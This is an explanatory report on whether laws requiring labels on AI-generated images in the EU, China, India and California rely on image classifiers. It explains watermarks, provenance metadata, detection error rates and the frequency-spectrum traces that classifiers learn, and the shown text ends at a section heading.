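# Can laws that require labels on AI-generated images rely on AI-image classifiers?

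## How can anyone tell that an image was made by AI?

An AI image generator is a program that produces a new picture, usually from a written description. Many of today's generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. According to Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, the field began growing from a research niche into a widely used technology in 2014. By 2023, casual viewers could no longer tell real images from fake ones, according to Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*.

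Several jurisdictions now require a label, meaning a visible notice, on some AI-generated images. Whoever made an image knows whether it needs a label, but anyone else needs evidence, and looking at the image is no longer enough.

### Three kinds of evidence

A classifier is a model trained on large collections of real and generated images to compute a score from an image's pixels alone. A high score means that the image resembles the generated ones. Whoever wants to check an image runs the classifier once the image is in circulation. The company behind the generator doesn't have to do anything, which makes the method attractive. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, calls this "forensic detection" and defines it as detection that requires no prior marking. A negative result means only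 that the score fell below a chosen threshold. The image may be a photograph, but it may also come from a generator whose traces the classifier never learned, or its traces may have been lost after it was generated. When Corvi and colleagues heavily compressed images from the generator Stable Diffusion, the compression artefacts completely hid the generator's traces.

A watermark is a signal in an image's pixels that people cannot see but a matching decoder can detect. The provider, the company that supplies the generator, has to add it before the image reaches the user. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's system, in which an encoder adds the watermark to the finished image, so the same watermark works with any generator. Other systems add the signal during generation. Each technique generally needs its own decoder, so a negative result is at best evidence that the image lacks one kind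 of watermark. The image could still have come from an AI generator that uses a different watermark or none.

Provenance metadata is a signed record of an image's origin and edits that is attached to the file and does not change the pixels. The best-known format is Content Credentials, an open standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The digital signature lets a reader check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it. The provider has to attach the record when the image is created, and every later editing tool and platform has to keep it. Camera makers and news organisations sign files in the same format, so metadata can also help show that a photograph is authentic. Missing metadata is very weak evidence of how an image was made, because ordinary use can remove it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer,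 more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, changes of file format and screenshots among the causes.

OpenAI adds both Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark to the images it generates, but warns that either signal shows only that one of its tools processed the image. Neither signal shows how much of the image the tool made, or whether the user had uploaded a photograph for editing.

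### One image, from generator to feed

Marking, detecting and labelling are separate acts, and different parties usually perform them. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded high street and plans to post it on Instagram.

OpenAI attaches signed metadata to its images and adds a watermark. The AI Act makes providers responsible for this marking. The marks don't change how the picture looks, and OpenAI tells its customers that they do not replace visible labels.

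The user opens the picture on a phone, takes a screenshot and uploads that to Instagram. The screenshot is a new file, so the metadata is gone, but the watermark is in the pixels and may well still be there. It is now up to whoever holds the file to check for these signals. OpenAI offers a public verification page and an interface for developers, which, according to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, returns a separate result for each signal. For this screenshot, it would probably find a watermark but no metadata. If the user had also cropped the picture heavily, the watermark might be gone too, and OpenAI draws no definite conclusion when its tool finds neither. Instagram would then have only the pixels, the account's history and the uploader's word, so it would need a classifier to judge the image itself.

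Labelling comes last. The AI Act requires the deployer, the party that uses the generator to make and publish the image, to label deepfakes, which the Act defines as realistic images that would falsely appear authentic. Platforms also have their own rules. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram, which already required users to label AI-generated content, announced on 2 December 2026 that it would stop recommending users who leave realistic AI images and videos unlabelled. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the procedure of Meta, Instagram's owner. When Meta detects such content, it notifies the creator, who can either disclose the use of AI or ask for a review. The rule applies to the uploader, but enforcing it depends on what Meta can detect, and Instagram concedes that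 its systems "may not always get this right".

Platforms often failed to label AI-generated material in a March 2026 test by the news outlet Indicator. For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the material, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The outcome depended on the generator, the device used for the upload and the platform. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the OpenAI material, as the press standards body IPTC noted in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. Some images from Meta's own generator, which marks its output with a different kind of metadata, received a label on Instagram but none on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube. The conditions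 favoured labelling, because the tools came from large providers and the reporter was not trying to hide anything. Current figures may be better, since the test predates both the AI Act's marking duty, which took effect in August 2026, and Instagram's December announcement.

### Counting a test's mistakes

Any test for AI-generated images can mistake a real image for an AI-generated one or miss an AI-generated one, and these errors harm different people. For example, a hypothetical test run on 1,000 images, 100 of them AI-generated, might give the following results.

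| | Test calls it AI-generated | Test passes it as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Real images | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of AI-generated images that the test classifies as real, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of real images that the test classifies as AI-generated, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of images classified as AI-generated that really are, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. People easily confuse precision with the false alarm rate. In this table, more than one in three images classified as AI-generated are real, even though the false alarm rate is only 5%, because there are nine times as many real images as AI-generated ones. With 500 images of each kind and the same two error rates, precision would rise to 94%.

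For the same reason, overall accuracy is a poor guide. The test above gets 935 of 1,000 images right, but a test that classified every image as real would get 900 right while detecting none of the AI-made ones.

By these definitions, Instagram's labelling had a miss rate of 86% in the Indicator audit. The audit could not measure a false alarm rate because Indicator posted only AI-generated material.

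Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which an image counts as AI-generated. Lowering the threshold catches more AI-generated images but also flags more real ones. To measure performance without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of AI-generated images caught against the share of real images wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI-generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. For example, if three generated images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three real ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the generated image scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Pure guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

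A platform has to label images at a particular threshold, so for a labelling duty the miss rate and the false alarm rate at that threshold matter more than the AUC. For example, if every generated image scores above every real one, but half of the generated ones fall below the threshold, the AUC is a perfect 1 and the miss rate is 50%.

### The frequency spectrum

Classifiers can draw on many features of an image. The frequency spectrum matters a great deal for their reliability. It describes how the image's energy is split between coarse structure (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). In a landscape photograph, the change from bright sky to dark ground is coarse structure because brightness changes slowly, over hundreds of pixels. Grass and hair are fine detail because brightness changes every few pixels.

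To make this exact, one treats the image as a sum of striped wave patterns of every width and direction. The two-dimensional Fourier transform gives the strength of each pattern. For an image of M × N pixels with brightness x(m, n) at position (m, n), it is

X(k, l) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(km/M + ln/N))

where the sums run over all pixels. The pair (k, l) picks out one pattern, with k light–dark cycles along one side of the image and l along the other. The magnitude |X(k, l)| measures how strongly that pattern is present, and its square is the pattern's power. Dividing k and l by the image's dimensions gives frequencies in cycles per pixel. Zero corresponds to the image's average brightness, and 0.5 to stripes that alternate light, dark, light, dark from one pixel to the next, the finest that a pixel grid can hold.

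The result is still a two-dimensional map with as many entries as the image has pixels. Researchers reduce it to a curve, called the radial profile, by averaging over direction. They average the magnitudes of all patterns whose frequency f = √((k/M)² + (l/N)²) falls within a thin ring, then repeat this for each ring further out. Corvi and colleagues computed the profile in 128 steps from 0 to 0.5 and averaged it over 1,000 images from each source. Averaging over direction loses the differences between directions, and photographs have more power along the horizontal and vertical than along the diagonals.

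For photographs the curve has a remarkably regular shape. Power falls roughly as 1/f², so magnitude falls roughly as 1/f. Setting the power at 0.05 cycles per pixel to 1, the rule gives:

| Frequency (cycles per pixel) | Width of one light–dark cycle | Power | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 pixels | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 pixels | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | 5 pixels | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 pixels | 1/64 | 1/8 |

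Each time the frequency doubles, a single pattern has a quarter of the power, but the ring of patterns becomes twice as wide and twice as long, so it holds four times as many. Each ring therefore has the same total power. This is why researchers describe photographs as scale-invariant, meaning that zooming in or out changes their statistics little.

Research on this power law in natural images goes back to at least 1987, according to *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025). That paper repeats one common explanation, that a scene is a collage of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. Others attribute it to near objects hiding far ones, and *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) discusses the dispute. The measurements are better established than the explanations. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies for fifteen patches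 of a single photograph from the Okavango Delta in Botswana. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a slope close to −2 over more than a tenfold range of frequencies for random patches from a larger collection.

The exponent of 2 is only approximate. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reports that the researchers Ruderman and Bialek photographed a state park in New Jersey and found an exponent of about 1.81. With that exponent, power would fall to about 1/43 over the three doublings in the table, instead of 1/64. The exponent barely changed when Ruderman reduced the pictures to pure black and white, so it seems to be a stable property of those scenes. Other kinds of image have other exponents, so a departure from 1/f² does not prove that an image is AI-generated. A fair test compares the image with photographs of the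 same kind.

Corvi and colleagues compared images from generators available by 2023 with the photographs used to train each generator. At spatial frequencies between 0.2 and 0.5 cycles per pixel, most of the photographs followed a power law almost perfectly. The generated images departed from it in one or more frequency ranges, partly because of how generators build up fine detail. The exception among the photographs was a collection of real faces that earlier resizing had smoothed. Its profile was close to that of some generated images.

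A classifier can use such a difference only while it exists. This makes it a fragile basis for a legal duty, because whoever must label AI-generated images can label only those they recognise. The person who uploaded the picture of the flooded street knows what it is, but the platform has only the file, which may no longer carry a mark. The question is whether a classifier can identify AI-generated images reliably enough for a law to depend on it.

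## Which labelling laws depend on classifiers?

The European Union, China, India and California all have rules on marking or labelling AI-generated images. The duties require different kinds of evidence. A provider that marks its own generator's output doesn't have to detect anything, and neither does someone who discloses that they made a picture with AI. A platform that has to act on existing marks needs software that reads them. A platform that has to label images nobody has marked or declared must judge from each image whether it was made with AI. With millions of uploads a day, that takes a classifier, perhaps backed by human reviewers.

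The EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act don't require anyone to use a classifier. The Chinese and Indian rules don't mention classifiers, but large platforms there can hardly comply without one.

### Duties on whoever made the image

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible".

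This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), an amending law called the AI Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add marks. That extension has now expired, but images those systems produced earlier are still in circulation and may carry no mark. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 gives specific steps for meeting the law's general wording. Providers that sign it have to mark images that can spread online with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark because, according to the drafters, no single technique currently meets all four legal requirements. One layer is enough for a generator inside a closed product that prevents its output from leaving, such as a car's navigation system. A provider may also use a single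 technique if it can prove to the authorities that the technique meets the same standard. Providers may keep logs or fingerprints of their output to check later whether a file came from their system, but only as a supplement to the marks.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have concluded that the Code is adequate, so providers can use it to demonstrate compliance, although signing it is not conclusive proof. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* notes that the Commission has endorsed no other EU-wide framework for this purpose, and that companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny.

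Article 5 of China's regulation, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), has required providers since 1 September 2025 to write metadata into every generated file. The metadata must record that the content is AI-generated, who provided the service and a reference number. The regulation only encourages watermarks. In a Q&A accompanying the Chinese text, Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), the regulator explained that watermarking media files was still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. A screenshot removes metadata, the only hidden mark China requires, so its platforms have more unmarked images to recognise.

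Chinese providers must also put a visible label on content that could confuse the public. If a user asks for a version without this label, the provider may supply one as long as the user agreement spells out the user's own labelling duty and the provider keeps logs for at least six months. The metadata must stay in the file either way.

India's amended IT Rules (Gazette of India, 2026) came into force on 20 February 2026. A service that lets users create or alter realistic synthetic images must label them prominently. "To the extent technically feasible", it must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, with an identifier for the service that made the image. It may not let users remove the label or the provenance mechanism. The rules don't require any particular standard or a digital signature. The human rights organisation WITNESS criticises this in *India’s Synthetic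 Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), because software elsewhere may be unable to read a mark added in India, and nobody could tell whether someone had altered it.

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942 of 2024, amended by AB 853 in October 2025) applies to providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They have to embed a hidden disclosure in the images and offer users a visible one. The amended Act set its starting date as 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000 for each day it continues.

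Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use an AI system and for how they use it. An advertising agency that makes a deepfake of a celebrity is a deployer, but its individual designers are not, and neither is a client that orders the advertisement and leaves the use of AI to the agency.

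The Act also exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The Commission's examples include individuals who make deepfakes for themselves and spread them on social media. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional.

This exemption covers a large share of what ordinary users post. Suppose the person who generated the flooded high street put it on Instagram as a joke. That person is exempt and Instagram isn't a deployer, so the AI Act doesn't require anyone to put a visible label on the picture. If the same person ran a news account for profit, they would have to label it.

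China has no such exemption. Under Article 10, anyone who publishes AI-generated content through a platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. India regulates users indirectly, by requiring large platforms to ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic.

All these duties fail when the person who knows whether an image is AI-generated doesn't say so, and some images aren't covered by the marking duties either. The AI Act covers free and open-source AI systems, but the European Commission excludes open-source components, including models, that don't amount to a complete AI system. Someone who downloads such a model and runs it at home may produce images that nobody had a duty to mark. China and California try to close this kind of gap by regulating the companies that distribute generators. Chinese app stores must ask whether an app offers generative AI and check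 its labelling documents. From 1 January 2027, California's Act bars sites that host generators for download from knowingly offering ones that don't add the required disclosures. Neither measure requires distributors to examine images or applies to copies that people have already downloaded.

### Reading marks that are already there

Under a stricter reading of the AI Act, the word "detectable" in Article 50(2) could mean that an image must remain detectable even after somebody strips its marks. A tool that reads marks can't detect such an image, so providers would need a classifier as a fallback. The guidelines give this reading some support, since they define robustness as the ability to identify a provider's output even after common alterations and adversarial attacks.

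But most of the European Commission's guidelines suggest that the law relies on detecting providers' marks rather than on classifiers. The Commission writes that providers should supply a means of detection for every marking technique they use. It defines effectiveness partly as the ability of providers' tools "to detect their marks", and describes a detection tool as typically looking for technical markers or signatures. Providers also don't have to use a technique that is unavailable or technically unfeasible.

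Under Measure 2.2 of the Code of Practice, providers "may" add forensic detection, such as classifiers, and the Code uses "may" for purely voluntary steps. The independent experts who drafted the Code explain that, when it was published, such tools were "not deemed mature enough to comply with the quality requirements" of the marking and detection duty in Article 50(2). The Commission and the AI Board later found the Code adequate with that statement in it.

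Even the voluntary version covers only images that came from the provider's own system, or from the model underneath it, and have lost their marks. A platform would need to recognise the output of every generator. A provider that offers forensic detection may show the results only to verified experts, such as fact-checkers, researchers and authorities. Where technically feasible, the provider also has to say that a result comes from forensic detection rather than from a mark, so that nobody mistakes an estimate for a signed record.

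This could change without an amendment to the Act. Article 50(2) refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and the guidelines require providers to adapt as the state of the art develops. The Commission's AI Office will also review the Code at least every two years. If classifiers became accepted good practice, national authorities might start to expect providers to use them. But the bar is fairly high, because the guidelines define the state of the art as what practitioners accept on the basis of consolidated findings, which doesn't necessarily include the latest experimental research.

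The Code's requirements for marks are already firm. Every signatory must provide a working detector for each marking technique it uses. It can run an online service, distribute software or publish a specification that others can build on. If the general public may see the images, it must also have access to the detector. Detection must be free, but a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very large numbers of requests if its running costs are substantial. Even then, authorities, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations get unlimited free access. When a provider replaces a detector, the new one must still recognise images that carry the old marks.

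Detection under Article 50(2) relies on viewers to check images themselves. The Act requires information to reach people by the time they are first exposed to the content. For detection results, the European Commission interprets this as the moment when someone wants to check an image and opens the tool. Someone who scrolls past the picture of the flooded high street without suspecting anything gets no notice under this duty.

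Platforms could check images for everyone, but the AI Act doesn't require them to. According to the guidelines, a platform that only hosts or transmits other people's content is not a deployer. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, and to take proportionate and feasible measures that help people detect AI-generated content. A platform that offers its own generator, as Meta does, is also a provider and has to mark that generator's output, but this doesn't oblige it to recognise output from other generators. Instagram's December rule against unlabelled AI images is therefore company policy rather than a requirement of the AI Act.

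Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to requiring platforms to recognise AI-generated images. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to elections and public debate from manipulated content. Article 35 lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the measures they may take. The European Commission expects machine-readable marks to help platforms find and label such content. A platform could also use a classifier for this, but the law lets it choose how to reduce the risk and doesn't require it to recognise every unmarked image.

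California is more specific about what platforms must look for. From 1 January 2027, AB 853 requires large platforms to check content for provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. They must tell users when this data reliably shows that content was generated or substantially altered by AI, or captured by a camera, and they may not knowingly strip the data. WITNESS, which lobbied for the reference to standards, approves of it because it makes marks readable across services without prescribing one technology. If a file contains no such data, the platform doesn't have to disclose anything or guess whether AI made the content.

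Since the Act took effect, Californian providers have also had to offer the public a free detection tool. A tool that only reads marks seems sufficient, because it must report the provenance data it finds, and providers must embed a hidden disclosure that it can detect. The duty is slightly broader on paper, since the tool must let users assess whether the provider's own system created or altered an image. But no provision requires a provider to identify images from other companies' generators, or to use a classifier when its own marks are gone.

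Platforms in China must read marks too. Article 6(1) requires them to check each file's metadata and add a conspicuous notice if it identifies the content as AI-generated. If there is no such metadata but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, Article 6(2) requires a notice saying that it may be AI-generated. Software can easily carry out both steps, but Article 6 also covers files with neither metadata nor a declaration.

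### Images with no mark and no declaration

Article 6(3) applies when a platform detects a visible label "or other traces of generation and synthesis". The platform must then tell the public that the content is suspected of being AI-generated, even if neither the provider nor the uploader has confirmed that it is.

In the Chinese text from the Cyberspace Administration of China, a platform that detects a label or other traces identifies the content as suspected AI-generated content and adds the notice. The English translation in AGORA has the platform detect traces "and it can be identified as suspected" AI-generated content. That wording might suggest an extra condition, that someone must still decide whether the traces are strong enough.

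It is less clear how hard a platform has to look. Article 6(1) expressly requires platforms to verify the metadata, whereas Article 6(3) applies only once a platform has detected something. On a narrow reading, a platform that ran no classifier would rarely detect anything and so would rarely have to add this notice. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Oxford China Policy Lab, 2026) reads the duty more broadly, to include active detection. Other Chinese rules make that reading plausible. A 2021 regulation already required recommendation services that discovered unlabelled synthetic content to label it before distributing it further.

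China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also consulted on guidelines for detecting AI-generated text, images, audio and video in the summer of 2025. It adopted them on 28 August, four days before the labelling duty began. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines for Detecting AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), the guidelines are meant to help platforms identify suspected content. This suggests that the duty involves more than reading metadata. But the guidelines are not binding, and OCPL finds them vague.

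The broad phrase "other traces" could include a watermark, a generator's logo in the corner or statistical patterns in the pixels. Software can look for logos and known watermarks without a classifier. OCPL reports that when software finds neither, platforms use classifiers and human review.

In all three situations, platforms must also write new metadata into the file. According to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, this metadata includes whether the content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI-generated content. If a classifier wrongly flags a photograph, the next platform to receive the file may find the suspicion in its metadata and treat it as information about the photograph's origin.

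India's rule is more explicit about active checking. It applies to social media platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India, a threshold given in Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. Rule 4(1A) sets out three steps, all of which the platform has to take before it displays an upload:

1. It requires the user to declare whether the material is synthetic.
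2. It uses "appropriate technical measures, including automated tools or other suitable mechanisms", to verify the declaration, taking account of the material's nature, format and source.
3. It adds a prominent label if either the declaration or the technical check confirms that the material is synthetic.

A platform has little to verify when a user admits to using AI, but a declaration that an image is real is harder to check. If the file contains a mark from a generator, the platform can reject the declaration. If there is no mark, the declaration may still be false. Signed metadata from a camera could support the declaration, but the rule doesn't require photographs to have any. Without a mark or metadata, the platform can only examine the image itself, and since it has to check before publication, it can't wait for other users to report a fake.

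The phrase "other suitable mechanisms" arguably lets a platform comply without a classifier. Human reviewers would satisfy the wording, and a system that only reads marks might too, if a court considered that reasonable. An explanation attached to the rule supports this reading, since it describes the platform's responsibility as taking "reasonable and proportionate technical measures". But the same sentence extends that responsibility to ensuring that no synthetic material appears without a declaration or label. A platform that checked only for marks would miss every unmarked image whose uploader lied, so it would struggle to show that it had met this duty. Services of this size cannot have people review every upload.

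Another change in the same amendments suggests that the government was serious about the duty. A neighbouring provision had required large platforms to "endeavour to deploy" technology to detect child abuse material and certain other content. According to the Gazette of India, the government deleted "endeavour to", which made deployment an obligation. The new rule on synthetic material is also worded as an obligation.

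Indian law penalises platforms indirectly. It shields them from liability for what users post, provided that they exercise due diligence. A platform that "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" unlawful synthetic material counts as having failed in that duty and, as WITNESS points out, risks losing the shield. The word "knowingly" offers some protection, because a platform doesn't knowingly let through an image that a reasonable classifier misses. Ignoring a high score would be harder to explain, so running a classifier can create the knowledge on which liability depends.

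A separate Indian duty requires services that let people create or share synthetic material to use technical measures to stop any of it that breaks the law, including deceptive depictions of real people and events. Software would have to recognise that an image is synthetic and also assess whether it is deceptive. Classifiers of the kind discussed here do not assess deceptiveness.

WITNESS objects to the whole design. It argues that current detection tools produce too many false positives and false negatives to support legal obligations, and that authentic footage of human rights abuses could be labelled as synthetic. The rules also contain no procedure for users to challenge a mistaken label. WITNESS has campaigned for provenance standards for years and prefers them to detection, but it bases its view of detection on its own benchmark and on casework in which its experts examine suspected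 deepfakes. The experts who drafted the EU's Code reached a similar judgement about the technology four months later.

Indian law also covers a different set of images from the one classifiers try to detect. Its definition applies only to material that looks real and depicts a person or event in a way that people are likely to take for the real thing. It excludes routine editing, such as noise reduction and colour adjustment, that doesn't materially change the meaning. So neither an obviously unreal AI-generated cartoon nor a news photograph sharpened with AI needs a label, but a classifier might flag both. The AI Act's marking requirement also excludes some edits. The European Commission exempts removing red-eye and colouring black-and-white pictures, but not replacing a face or inserting a person who wasn't there. China's definition, which covers anything that AI technology generates or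 synthesises, is closer to what classifiers try to detect.

### How enforcement has gone

China has the longest record of enforcing a duty to label unmarked content. After nearly ten months, OCPL found that major platforms had updated their user agreements and announced their compliance, but that detection was both missing AI-generated content and flagging human work. In February 2026, a researcher at the publication ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI-generated videos on the platform Rednote. In early June, after another official campaign had begun, OCPL still found unlabelled videos there and on WeChat. Digital artists complained that platforms were labelling their work as possibly AI-generated, and some had begun livestreaming their drawing to prove the work was theirs.

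These are observations by people browsing the platforms, mostly of videos, so they can't be used to estimate a miss rate or a false alarm rate for images. They do show that both kinds of error persist where labels are mandatory and regulators run repeated enforcement campaigns. That is unsurprising given that Rednote receives more than 9 million posts a day. One campaign by the Cyberspace Administration removed 960,000 items in two months, not all of them unlabelled AI content.

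The labelling measures contain no fines of their own and refer to penalties in other laws. In OCPL's assessment, regulators tolerate some failure and use periodic campaigns to limit it. China's mandatory technical standard specifies details such as the size of visible labels, but not how accurately platforms must detect unlabelled content. The EU's Code discusses error rates without setting numerical limits, and India's rules give no figures. Chinese and Indian platforms must therefore label unmarked images, but there is no official limit on how many they may miss or how many photographs they may wrongly flag.

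Later changes in India and the EU haven't altered who needs a classifier. Chambers' *India Tightens Oversight on AI-Generated Content Under IT Rules* (2026) describes a further Indian proposal that would keep labels clearly visible for as long as synthetic material is on display. The proposal doesn't address how platforms find the images that need labels. In the EU, the end of the extension on 2 December should increase the share of new images that carry marks, but the AI Act still doesn't require platforms to recognise images whose marks have been stripped.

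The table sorts the main duties by the evidence they require. "Required in practice" means the law doesn't mention classifiers, but a large platform has no other realistic way to deal with unmarked images.

| Duty | Duty-holder | Evidence needed | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act Article 50(2): mark output | Provider | Knowledge of its own output | Unnecessary |
| EU, AI Act Article 50(2): make output detectable | Provider | Its own marks | Allowed as an optional extra |
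| EU, AI Act Article 50(4): disclose deepfakes | Professional deployer | Knowledge of how it made the image | Unnecessary |
| EU, Digital Services Act: reduce systemic risks | Very large platform or search engine | Depends on the measures it chooses | Allowed |
| China, Article 5: add metadata | Provider | Knowledge of its own output | Unnecessary |
| China, Article 10: declare AI content | User | Knowledge of how the content was made | Unnecessary |
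| China, Article 6(1) and (2): label marked or declared content | Platform | Metadata or the user's declaration | Unnecessary |
| China, Article 6(3): label suspected content | Platform | A visible label or other detected traces | Required in practice |
| India, Rule 3(3): label and add metadata | Service that offers the generating tool | Knowledge of its own output | Unnecessary |
| India, Rule 4(1A): verify users' declarations | Platform with over 5 million users in India | Marks if present, otherwise the image itself | Required in practice |
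| California: embed a disclosure and offer a detection tool | Provider with over 1 million monthly users | Knowledge of its own output, and its own marks | Unnecessary |
| California, from 2027: find and disclose provenance data | Large platform | Standard provenance data in the file | Unnecessary |

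## Why do classifiers learn differences in the frequency spectrum?

Some labelling duties depend on classifiers in practice, so it matters what classifiers learn. Training adjusts a classifier until its scores fit the labels on its example images, and differences in the frequency spectrum are among the easiest features to learn. Some of these differences come from the way generators build images, and others from the way researchers collected and stored the images.

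### Peaks from upsampling

Most generators compute a small version of the picture and then enlarge it, which is called upsampling. When a network enlarges by a factor of r, each value becomes a block of r × r pixels, and the network computes pixels at different positions in the block differently. If the left edge of each block comes out slightly too bright, that error repeats every r pixels, so it contains only frequencies that are multiples of 1/r cycles per pixel. Its energy is therefore concentrated in sharp peaks in the spectrum.

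The mathematics is simplest for a method that places the small image's values r pixels apart and fills the gaps with zeros. For a single row of values z(n) with Fourier transform Z, the enlarged row has the transform

Y(f) = Σₙ z(n) · e^(−2πi·f·r·n) = Z(rf)

Z repeats each time its argument grows by 1, so Y repeats each time f grows by 1/r. The strong low-frequency part of the image therefore reappears at 1/r, 2/r and so on. Later layers have to filter out these copies, and whatever they miss shows up as peaks in the spectrum.

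Corvi and colleagues subtracted a denoised copy from each image to remove most of the scene, then averaged the spectra of what was left, which made the peaks visible. They compared three latent diffusion models, which run the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image and enlarge the result at the end. Two enlarge by a factor of 4, and their images' spectra had peaks at multiples of 1/4. The third enlarges by a factor of 8, and its images' spectra had peaks at multiples of 1/8.

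A generator need not produce such peaks. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on generative adversarial networks, an older family of generators. In that work, replacing the zero-filling step in the last enlargement largely removed the differences in how their spectra fell off at high frequencies.

### Noise lost in the autoencoder

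Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion use an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses an image and a decoder network that rebuilds it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduces each block of 8 × 8 pixels, which holds 192 colour values, to four numbers. These numbers can store shapes and textures but very little of the random grain that a camera's sensor adds to every photograph.

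Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) formalize this argument in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*. They write a photograph as x = s + n, where s is the scene and n is the sensor noise, and call the compressed version z. If training minimizes the average squared difference between the photograph and its reconstruction, the best reconstruction is the conditional mean E[x | z], the average of all the photographs that compress to the same z. The noise in these photographs differs at random, so averaging cancels it.

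The law of total variance shows what this does to the spectrum. If X is the photograph's Fourier coefficient at some frequency, then

Var(X) = Var(E[X | z]) + E[Var(X | z)]

The left side is the variance among the original photographs, and the first term on the right is the variance among their reconstructions. The last term can't be negative, so the reconstructions never vary more than the originals. Since the average coefficient is the same for both, the reconstructions can't have more power either.

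The loss is greatest at high frequencies because the scene's power falls steeply there. Suppose that scene power follows the 1/f² rule and that the noise has the same power at every frequency. If the autoencoder keeps the whole scene and none of the noise, the result is:

| Frequency (cycles per pixel) | Scene power | Noise power | Photograph | Reconstruction | Power lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
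| 0.05 | 64 | 1 | 65 | 64 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 16 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The inequality holds only if the decoder's output is close to the conditional mean. For the loss to fall mainly on high frequencies, z must also carry almost none of the noise. Nebioglu and colleagues describe this second condition as empirically motivated rather than guaranteed.

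The condition on the decoder is the more doubtful of the two. Besides squared error, developers train modern autoencoders on a perceptual loss, which compares images using another network's features, and an adversarial loss, which penalises reconstructions that a second network can tell from real images. The adversarial loss rewards realistic grain, so the decoder may generate fine detail instead of averaging it away. The paper counters that perceptual losses ignore sensor noise and that eightfold compression strictly limits how much fine detail z can hold. But that limit applies only to detail copied from the original image, because the decoder can add detail that isn't stored in z.

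A second derivation in the same paper also allows for detail that the decoder makes up. It assumes that z can carry only a fixed amount of information. Each time the detail becomes twice as fine, there are four times as many values to describe, so the share of the original energy that survives falls by a factor of four. The formula then adds a separate term for the made-up detail. This term is zero only if the output is exactly the conditional mean.

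Experiments confirm that the autoencoder changes the spectrum. When Nebioglu and colleagues passed photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without generating anything, the error increased with the amount of fine detail in the photograph (a correlation of 0.94). The correlation was almost the same for the newer generators SDXL and FLUX.1. They also measured the shift in the spectrum of the unedited parts of photographs that a generator had partly repainted. The pass through the autoencoder alone reproduced 97.3% of this shift, and the diffusion process added another 1.6%. The autoencoder therefore causes nearly all of the shift, but these figures don't show whether it removes power or adds it, because either change increases the distance between two spectra.

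### An upturn at the highest frequencies

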